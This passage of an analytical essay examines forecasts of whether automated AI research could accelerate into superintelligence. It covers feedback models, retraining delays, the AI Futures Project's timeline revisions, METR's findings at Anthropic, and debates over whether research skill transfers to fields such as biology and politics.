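Ho and Whitfill agree that the number of AI copies isn't all that matters, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower r instead. If their compute correction is right, the other factors would have to multiply the corrected estimates by 1.6 to 2.5 to bring them back to 1. That is possible, but nobody has measured how large the combined effect of those factors is.

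The equation itself may not hold at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it ignores the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of existing data. For example, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.

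### Improvement in rounds

When r is above 1, the equation gives a date, which mathematicians call a singularity, on which software quality becomes infinite. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would take about 19 months in total. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen, since the equation would stop fitting reality before then.

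Ord also argues that the equation makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. A company builds a model and puts it to work on research, but that research doesn't improve the workforce until the next model is ready. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each round takes three months and increases software quality by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, quality rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after the fifth round, at 15 months, it is over three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but quality is still finite on every date because any period contains a finite number of rounds. If the same rule applied continuously, quality would become infinite after three months.

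Now suppose each round adds only 1 to software quality but takes half as long as the round before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, and quality grows without limit. A singularity therefore requires rounds to shrink towards zero length fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length has no upper limit. Growth faster than exponential is much easier to achieve, because rounds of fixed length can produce it if each brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

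Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds are very short, such as when an agent rewrites the software around it in seconds. But an agent that kept doing this while the underlying model stayed the same would probably soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

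If the generation time reached a minimum and each round still brought the same percentage gain, growth would settle into a new exponential, much faster than today's. It would level off later as the software approached some limit. Ord finds this quite plausible but warns that it could still be dangerous. If research became ten times as fast and never accelerated again, every year would still bring a decade of progress.

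Early data may not show which course progress is taking. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent is faster than exponential, but it need not lead to a singularity. The apparent trend also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Retraining time

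Training a new model from scratch can take up much of a round. Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most significant slow process that could hold back progress. In their 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about 16 days. Progress could keep to that schedule only if training runs became shorter, each run brought several doublings, or the company could improve its models without full retraining. Larger gains per run would not remove the delay entirely, because the old models have to do the research until the new one is ready.

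Shorter runs are plausible up to a point. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient. A company can use such a gain to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time. Suppose each round doubles training efficiency and the company splits the gain evenly, so that each run uses about 1.4 times as much effective compute as the last and takes about 29% less time. If the first run takes three months, the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the tenth takes about four days.

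Designing and testing a model also take time. If they added two weeks to each round, ten rounds would take about 15 months and make training about 1,000 times as efficient. No round could be shorter than two weeks, which rules out a singularity in Ord's sense, but the acceleration would still be enormous. The example assumes that the researchers could double efficiency again in each round, even as the rounds got shorter, which would require r to be well above 1.

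A company could also keep improving one model through post-training. This avoids another long pretraining run, but without one the model may eventually stop improving. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Tasks that resist automation

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model of several sectors, research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

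In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord's argument is a good reason to treat this result as a sign of very rapid growth rather than as a forecast of the date. The simulation also means that an r below 1 for software alone would not rule out acceleration, because better hardware and more money could make up the difference, though more slowly.

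Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks do not overturn their result if automation spreads quickly enough. Amdahl's law helps to explain why. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining human work, that limit doubles, and research can keep accelerating as long as the limit rises quickly enough. But if the last 5 percent of the work can't be automated for ten years, research can't go more than 20 times as fast as before during that time. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

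AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of a training run. If AI made one almost free but could not improve the other, the total cost would only halve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Chip code that already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to have "growth spurts", in which the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress until the easily improved parts stop mattering.

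### How near the threshold is

Acceleration could begin before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it going without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. People can still do part of the research, as long as progress doesn't depend on hiring more of them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, to express much the same condition. The number is above 1 when an improvement in AI's research ability adds enough to future research to outweigh the increasing difficulty of progress. On this view, the acceleration does not start at any particular level of intelligence.

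Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold by multiplying three quantities, whose product must be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale like the one METR used for Anthropic. They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer than the last. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

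The actual gain so far seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI made no difference then and now multiplies their productivity by 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. With Greenblatt's lower estimate of 1.7, each point would raise productivity by only about 3 percent.

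But the 9 percent is an average, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points raised the uplift only from 1 to 1.25 and the next eight raised it from 1.25 to 4, the later points would be worth almost 16 percent each, slightly above the threshold. Anthropic's staff surveys showed a jump of this size within seven months, but they were about coding, and a speedup in coding produces a much smaller speedup in research.

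The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2026 estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent a point. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

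In a research note on the paper, two of its authors call these figures very loose and a first draft. They write in METR (2026) that limits on data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. That seems a fair reading, though the data are too poor to say how close the threshold is.

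Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 12 in autumn 2026, which would be roughly 17 percent per point if it came from the same 16-point improvement. But they were using newer internal models, which presumably score higher, and their estimate may be as exaggerated as the earlier survey's. A better test would be to give similar research teams two successive models and compare how much they achieve with the same chips.

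## The expected path from automated research to superintelligence

Existing data do not show whether acceleration will sustain itself, so forecasters usually estimate how much work separates each milestone from the next and how fast AI systems would do it. They divide the work by the speed to get the time between milestones, then add up these times to get a date for superintelligence.

### Years of human work in a few months

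Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method in April 2025. They estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, such as four years from coder to researcher. They also estimated how many times faster software would improve with the AI systems available at each milestone. The ranges are 80 percent intervals.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
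|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15 percent chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Take the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher. At a constant speed-up of 25, the work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the AI researchers get better along the way, so the speed-up climbs towards 250. If it grows by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed, the time needed is

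(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years

or about 3.6 months. The same calculation gives 4.8 months for the gap before it and 1.9 months for the one after, a little over ten months in all. The simulations give a median of 13 months, mainly because the uncertainty is lopsided. A gap can easily turn out to be years longer than expected, but it can only be a few months shorter. If the 19 years were really 380, the top of the range, that step alone would take about six years.

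At a 250-fold speed-up, AI researchers would make a year of human progress every day and a half, and at 2,000-fold they would do it in under four and a half hours. The final step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, would take less time than a single frontier training run takes today, so retraining time is a serious problem for this forecast.

Forecasters disagreed even about the nearest gap, the step from coder to researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to take 0.3 years, while the combined estimate of four forecasters from FutureSearch was 0.55 years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

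### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The same month, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a three-stage simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence and lets compute and staff keep growing.

The first stage ends when AI automates coding. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the task length they think an automated coder would need to handle. They then adjust for slower growth in chips, money and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. They also think the trend should bend upwards by itself. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to rise much more steeply at some point.

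In the second stage, AI systems' research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI systems do all the research and each generation improves the next. By then, better coding helps less and less because the project already doesn't have enough chips to run all the code it has. Most of the further acceleration has to come from better taste, which lets the project learn more from each experiment.

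Better taste alone can sustain the acceleration only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company has just doubled its AI's capabilities, and the next doubling needs 50 percent more research effort than the last one did. If better taste has made each experiment worth 80 percent more, the next doubling takes 83 percent as long as the last (1.5/1.8). If each experiment is worth only 25 percent more, it takes 120 percent as long (1.5/1.25).

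In the median case of the December 2025 simulation, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, as in the less favourable example. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. Progress is still fast in the median case. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months, and the last would take about five.

In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in a few months, while in others progress fizzles out and has to wait for more compute. With Lifland's settings, there was a 26 percent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

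Kokotajlo expects a faster transition than Lifland does. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to Kokotajlo's view that AI's research taste improves faster with each step of progress. The two men's estimates of this rate differ by about 30 percent. Such a small difference has a large effect on their forecasts, which is a reason for caution. Kokotajlo trusts the simulation less for the speed of this transition than for the date when coding becomes automated.

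### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an automated coder. Brendan Halstead joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in August.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
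| August 2026, 80 percent interval | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The April revision in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was mostly a response to newer models. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. It would have to complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. He based this on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6, not on a new measurement of what an automated coder needs. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the forecast date forward by about half a year.

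By August the forecasters had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates coding uplift, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters think would accompany automated coding. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same person chose the inputs to all three, so the results are less independent than forecasts from three different people would be.

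The August version also simulates the training of the leading model. Previously, a better algorithm made the AI workforce more capable as soon as somebody discovered it. In this version, the company first has to train a model with the algorithm, which makes very fast transitions less likely.

In the April 2025 numbers, the 19 years of work took 3.6 months because the speed-up rose continuously from 25 to 250. If the company instead gave its AI workforce just one new model, halfway through the work, and the speed-up then jumped from 25 to 79, the work would take six months, even if training the new model caused no further delay. With no new model until the end, it would take nine months.

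METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts far more than any of these refinements. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

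They inferred from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their simulation had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They used the new figure to forecast in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
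| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain acceleration | 2027 |
| The full simulation, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

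The February date deserves the least weight. The forecasters got it by keeping only the few runs of their simulation in which progress had been unusually fast. If the simulation was wrong about 2026, those runs may be wrong about 2027 too. The date moves later when they also require the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they kept. They investigated why the simulation had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

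Most of the other methods extend recent trends without allowing for further acceleration, which could make their dates too late. But several rely on reports from Anthropic's staff or Claude about how useful Claude is, which could make their dates too early. METR's estimate of the acceleration is also very uncertain.

The forecasters had also compared events with their own scenario, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one averages many kinds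 of prediction and the later one covers only the speed-up, though the speed-up matters most for what happens next.

### Other forecasters and the companies' own targets

Davidson read the same METR report and came away less convinced. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that are easy to run together, namely how soon AI will automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating. On the first, Davidson updated strongly towards earlier dates. On the second, he breaks the feedback loop into links and asks how much the report says about each:

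1. **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought. Labour grew a great deal while capability rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
2. **More labour produces more research, even with limited compute.** The evidence here is only slightly better than before. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps. But compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
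3. **More research produces more capable AI.** This link looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way". The report can't settle the second link, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing. A better test would hold a company's stock of chips fixed while its AI workforce grew.

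In an earlier study, Davidson and Houlden examined how quick and how big a software intelligence explosion would be. According to the AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on trends in software efficiency, while its own simulation relies on research taste. Efficiency is easier to measure, but taste may matter more if the acceleration comes from AI researchers choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project's simulation can also include growth in a company's compute, which Davidson and Houlden's cannot.

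Cotra's forecast has shortened too. In an earlier 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. Supremacy would follow within another year, because at parity a company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Together, these estimates put supremacy at about 2031. In November, after METR's report, Cotra wrote that a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

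Clark thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two. He bases this on scores on many benchmarks, which have risen together. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, models have to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. These results are strong evidence about engineering, but much weaker evidence about the more creative parts of research.

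Several other people changed their minds in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. He expects AI to match top experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

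In a discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he may mean the automation of all work and not only AI research.

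The companies have given earlier dates than most of these forecasters. OpenAI's target for its automated researcher is March 2028, and Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but finds it imprecise and explains why it is unlikely to come true.

A company may set a target to motivate staff or attract investors, rather than to predict when it will succeed. But company leaders' recent forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that what these leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. If the leaders' ratio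 applied to the 15 months left before OpenAI's deadline, an automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030. However, the comparison covers only 18 months, and its milestones were easier than building an automated researcher.

### Which inputs rest on measurements

These forecasts combine good data about the recent past with guesses about systems that nobody has built.

| Input | What it rests on |
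|---|---|
| Length of coding tasks that AI can complete | METR's tests, which contain few tasks long enough for the newest models |
| Revenue of AI companies | Reported figures |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | A capability index |
| AI's share of that acceleration | METR's judgement, based largely on evidence the public can't see |
| Present coding uplift | An experiment outside the companies, staff surveys and private estimates |
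| How quickly research taste improves | Early tests on problems with clear scores, and judgement |
| Time horizon, uplift or revenue that corresponds to automated coding | Judgement |
| Human-only time between later milestones | Judgement |
| Speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 | Judgement, with some help from interviews for the 25 |

The measured inputs mostly affect forecasts of when AI will automate coding, while forecasts of what happens afterwards depend mostly on guesses. More data can therefore make forecasters agree about the next year or two while they still disagree about whether reaching superintelligence will take six months or ten years. Even good measurements leave a wide range of dates because, as Mowshowitz notes, a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a long way.

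### If the acceleration fades

In the slower simulations, each doubling takes longer than the last after AI has automated research, until the company has more good ideas than it can test. Progress then depends on new chips and data centres, which allow larger training runs and more experiments. The AI researchers may speed up again for a while each time compute grows.

Davidson thinks progress could also slow if much of it depends on algorithms that work only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but was not confident about this.

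AI could also shorten the wait for hardware. This is a main reason Lifland thinks superintelligence would probably follow automated coding within three years, even if better taste alone can't sustain the acceleration. Halstead also thinks AI's help with hardware would make a transition of five years or more quite unlikely. But he gives a 25 percent chance that unforeseen delays in sequential steps would make the transition take at least six months.

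If software progress is enough to reach superintelligence, advances in chips and robots could come afterward. An older essay, Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, considers limits on experiment compute and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and concludes that none of these would definitely slow progress much. It expects superintelligence to come first, then solve robotics and speed up other sciences within years. Cotra describes a similar order in the earlier post on Planned Obsolescence. Once AI research no longer needs people, she expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. Automating the production of AI would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

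On this fast course, slow construction delays only what superintelligence can do in the physical world. On the slower course, it delays superintelligence itself, because people working with less capable AI have to build most of the hardware first.

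## Whether better AI research leads to superintelligence in other fields

To become superintelligent, a system far better than people at AI research still has to become far better than them at nearly everything else, including running companies and curing diseases. The December 2025 simulation by the AI Futures Project converts research ability into general ability, a conversion the forecasters call "very rough". Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for how long this step would take, at the speed-ups they assume, runs from at most three and a half days to at least 500 years.

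People who expect the step to be short think that a superhuman AI researcher could work out how to train AI for other fields, much as it does for its own. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it could not do this from inside a data centre:

1. An AI system gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
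3. Learning more from each example does not solve this, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulation does not solve it either. Automated researchers cannot judge success at tasks they do not yet understand, and some data come into being only when people in a market make choices.
5. The data will therefore become available only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

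The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI workforce to keep raising its benchmark scores while only appearing to approach superintelligence. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence but expects it to take slow, expensive work in the outside world.

### Whether skill needs practice

Reed supports the first premise by pointing out how uneven AI abilities are. Models beat law graduates on the bar exam long before they could practise law, and they still lost at tic-tac-toe. Reed thinks this unevenness mostly reflects what developers train on. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, says each task takes one engineer a week and addresses one observed failure. Patel (2025) similarly argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers were close to an AI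 that learns as people do, they would have little reason to pay for tasks that teach it to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Greenblatt disagreed with Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt suspects that the training tasks look very different from the work people give the models, yet the models still get better at that work. It is hard to name a field where Claude Mythos is not much better than GPT-4 was, even among fields where success is hard to score.

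This is a good reply to the strong version of the premise, that a system improves only at what it has practised. But Greenblatt accepts that Mythos can still be significantly worse than a typical professional at parts of a job. Practice in one field has so far improved ability in others, but not to a superhuman level. A system could therefore be far better than people at AI research and only competent in many other fields.

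### Missing data and faster learning

Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to write code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Programmers put their actual work online. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job, which is like having chess commentary without the games. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

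There are exceptions, some of which Reed acknowledges. AI companies can learn from their own coding and from some of their own marketing and legal work. They could also build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though this would be expensive and take time.

Cotra's forecast in Planned Obsolescence depends on automated research producing systems that need orders of magnitude less data to learn a skill. One of Reed's two objections is that past gains in efficiency seem to have come largely from better data, not better algorithms. Greenblatt replies that most of the improvement in pretraining data came from learning how to select and filter existing text, which automated researchers could also do. Greenblatt adds that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel isn't convinced that lower spending makes data less important, because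 oil is only about 1.5 percent of GDP and the economy would stop without it. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are training models on old data with the newest methods, and on new data with old methods, to see how much data and methods each contribute.

Reed's other answer is that greater efficiency achieves nothing when there is no relevant data. That is true, but it isn't enough to support Reed's argument. Suppose a system today would need records of a million negotiations to match an expert negotiator, and research makes learning a thousand times as efficient. The system would then need 1,000. Someone would still have to let it negotiate, but a pilot project could provide that many negotiations without deployment throughout the economy.

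Greenblatt expects such learning to happen mostly on the job. Developers would train a system on a huge variety of unfamiliar tasks with limited resources, where it has to learn quickly from feedback. It could then join the chipmaker TSMC and learn the work there. As evidence, Greenblatt describes how models learn a large codebase. In an hour, the best models understand it about as well as a person does after a few weeks, whereas models from a year or two earlier might have matched a person's first day. But their understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. These comparisons are impressions, not measurements. The levelling off is also a problem for the argument, because a superhuman engineer would have to surpass that person.

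Reed doubts that isolated researchers could even develop a good method for learning on the job, since they would have no realistic range of problems to test it on. They could test it to some extent by keeping whole categories of task out of training. Greenblatt also suggests trials of a few days in the real world. But a method that works over a few days might not work for tasks that take years, so Reed's objection still has some force. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, commenting on an earlier post by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thought learning on the job was their only serious disagreement with Patel.

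### Simulation and deployment

Even in coding, where automatic checks work well, scores can be misleading. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A test that shows whether a new model is better at becoming president would be much harder to write.

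Reed's more ambitious claim comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Reed argues that nobody knows what millions of customers will want until they choose, so no simulator, however intelligent, can generate that information in advance. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for the board game Twilight Imperium, only to find the plan useless within minutes of playing real opponents.

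This seems right about markets, but human experts don't have the information either. A good entrepreneur launches a product, sees who buys it and changes it. To be superintelligent at this, an AI would only have to do it much better than people do. The argument shows that AI would have to try things in the world, but not how many attempts it would need.

Deployment may also be less of an obstacle than Reed suggests. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel has described what might look like a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do many different jobs across the economy and learn as they work. In a passage that a reader quotes on the same site, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to each learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. These diminishing returns would limit what very wide deployment can add, but they also mean that a company might get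 much of the benefit from a fairly small deployment.

Reed is therefore probably right that most fields require some contact with the real world. The claim that this contact must be long and economy-wide is much weaker. The delay this causes depends on how long each attempt takes, how many can run at once, and how clearly the results show what worked.

### Mathematics, biology and politics

AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. They can practise mathematics entirely inside a data centre, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language, and these checks can score millions of attempts. Reed's premises about missing data and simulation therefore fail in mathematics. Greenblatt points out that AI research is easier than mathematics in one respect, because a researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when the work is halfway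 done, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is.

Checking helps less with deciding what to prove or which new concepts are worth having. In August 2026, Patel had seen no AI-made theory comparable to group theory, a basic branch of algebra. Greenblatt replied that inventing group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, and that AI was already producing small new constructions of the same general kind.

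AI's successes in mathematics are good evidence that learning from checkable feedback works, but much weaker evidence that skill at AI research carries over to other fields, because developers can train models on mathematics directly. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

They expect progress in biology to rely more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Suppose a laboratory improves an enzyme in ten rounds, each with one week of planning and three weeks of experiments. If AI makes the planning instant, the project shrinks only from 40 weeks to 30. If AI also chooses better experiments, so that five rounds are enough, the project takes 15 weeks. Reed mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. That is a speed-up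 of five to ten times, far below the 250 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for software with a superintelligent AI researcher.

An AI system that learned far more than any person from the same experiments would be superhuman at biology, even if progress was slow because cells take time to grow. It could get some practice by predicting the results of completed experiments. But nobody has run most of the experiments that matter for new discoveries, so its training would slow once it had used up the completed ones.

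Management and politics are harder still, because a developer may learn little even from a finished attempt. Suppose a new AI manager raises a company's chance of a profitable year from 50 to 60 percent. A developer would need about 390 companies run by the old system and 390 by the new one, for a full year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Copies of an AI could run that many companies at once, if their owners agreed, but the test would still take a year. Short-term persuasion is easier to practise, since a developer could try messages on thousands of volunteers in a day. An AI would get few chances to practise winning elections or negotiating treaties, and each one would be different.

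Patel argues that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt thinks a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do pretty well, because most fields are "fundamentally pretty shallow". Neither has measurements to support their view. The claim that skill at AI research would quickly carry over to other fields is hardest to defend for political skill.

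Greenblatt also argues that AI may not need political skill to transform the world. Systems that were extremely good at designing chips, building factories and operating robots could rapidly expand the economy and their own computing power. Patel similarly argues that visitors to the 18th century who could build steamships and machine guns would not have to understand Parliament. Without political skill, these AI systems would fall short of top-expert-dominating AI, though their effects might be as large. This approach avoids the problem of scoring political performance, but AI would still need practice in the physical world to build factories and operate robots.

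### Lambert's brakes on an intelligence explosion

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that AI research will accelerate dramatically or that its gains will spread easily to other fields. His April 2025 post *State of play of AI progress* argues that benchmark scores rise quickly because developers target the benchmarks, and some pay for training data that look practically identical to the test questions. AI improves where developers concentrate their efforts, "not really by accident". Lambert saw no sign that language models would follow the same path as AlphaGo, which only had to play one game. He expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and he did not expect AI's intelligence to fundamentally change any field.

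AI has since changed mathematics, contrary to his forecast. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also counts against the forecast, even if extra research compute explains part of it. His account of where AI improves has held up better, since mathematics has the kind of clear signal that developers can optimize for.

Lambert also argued that if research could speed itself up, companies would give it more of their chips and serve fewer customers. A commenter on the post replied that returns may be quite different once AI does the research, and that faster software progress could pay for itself by making models cheaper to run. These objections make companies' 2025 spending rather weak evidence about automated research.

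In March 2026, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* conceded a good deal. Lambert now thought that engineering was becoming automated, that basic model research would follow, and that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. He still expected progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential, for three reasons:

- **Narrow optimisation.** Agents are good at raising one score, but the best researchers make many improvements work together in one general model.
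- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher can keep three or four agents usefully busy, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.
- **Control of resources.** People will go on deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Tests of whole projects support the point about narrow optimisation, since agents that could raise clear scores still wrote papers that specialists rejected. The limit on numbers has barely been reached, as OpenAI's researchers were using only about three days of agent work per human day in August 2026. People still control the resources, and none of the work in Anthropic's July sample was fully autonomous. But human control is a choice, and a company that saw AI using chips better than its staff did would have a strong reason to change it.

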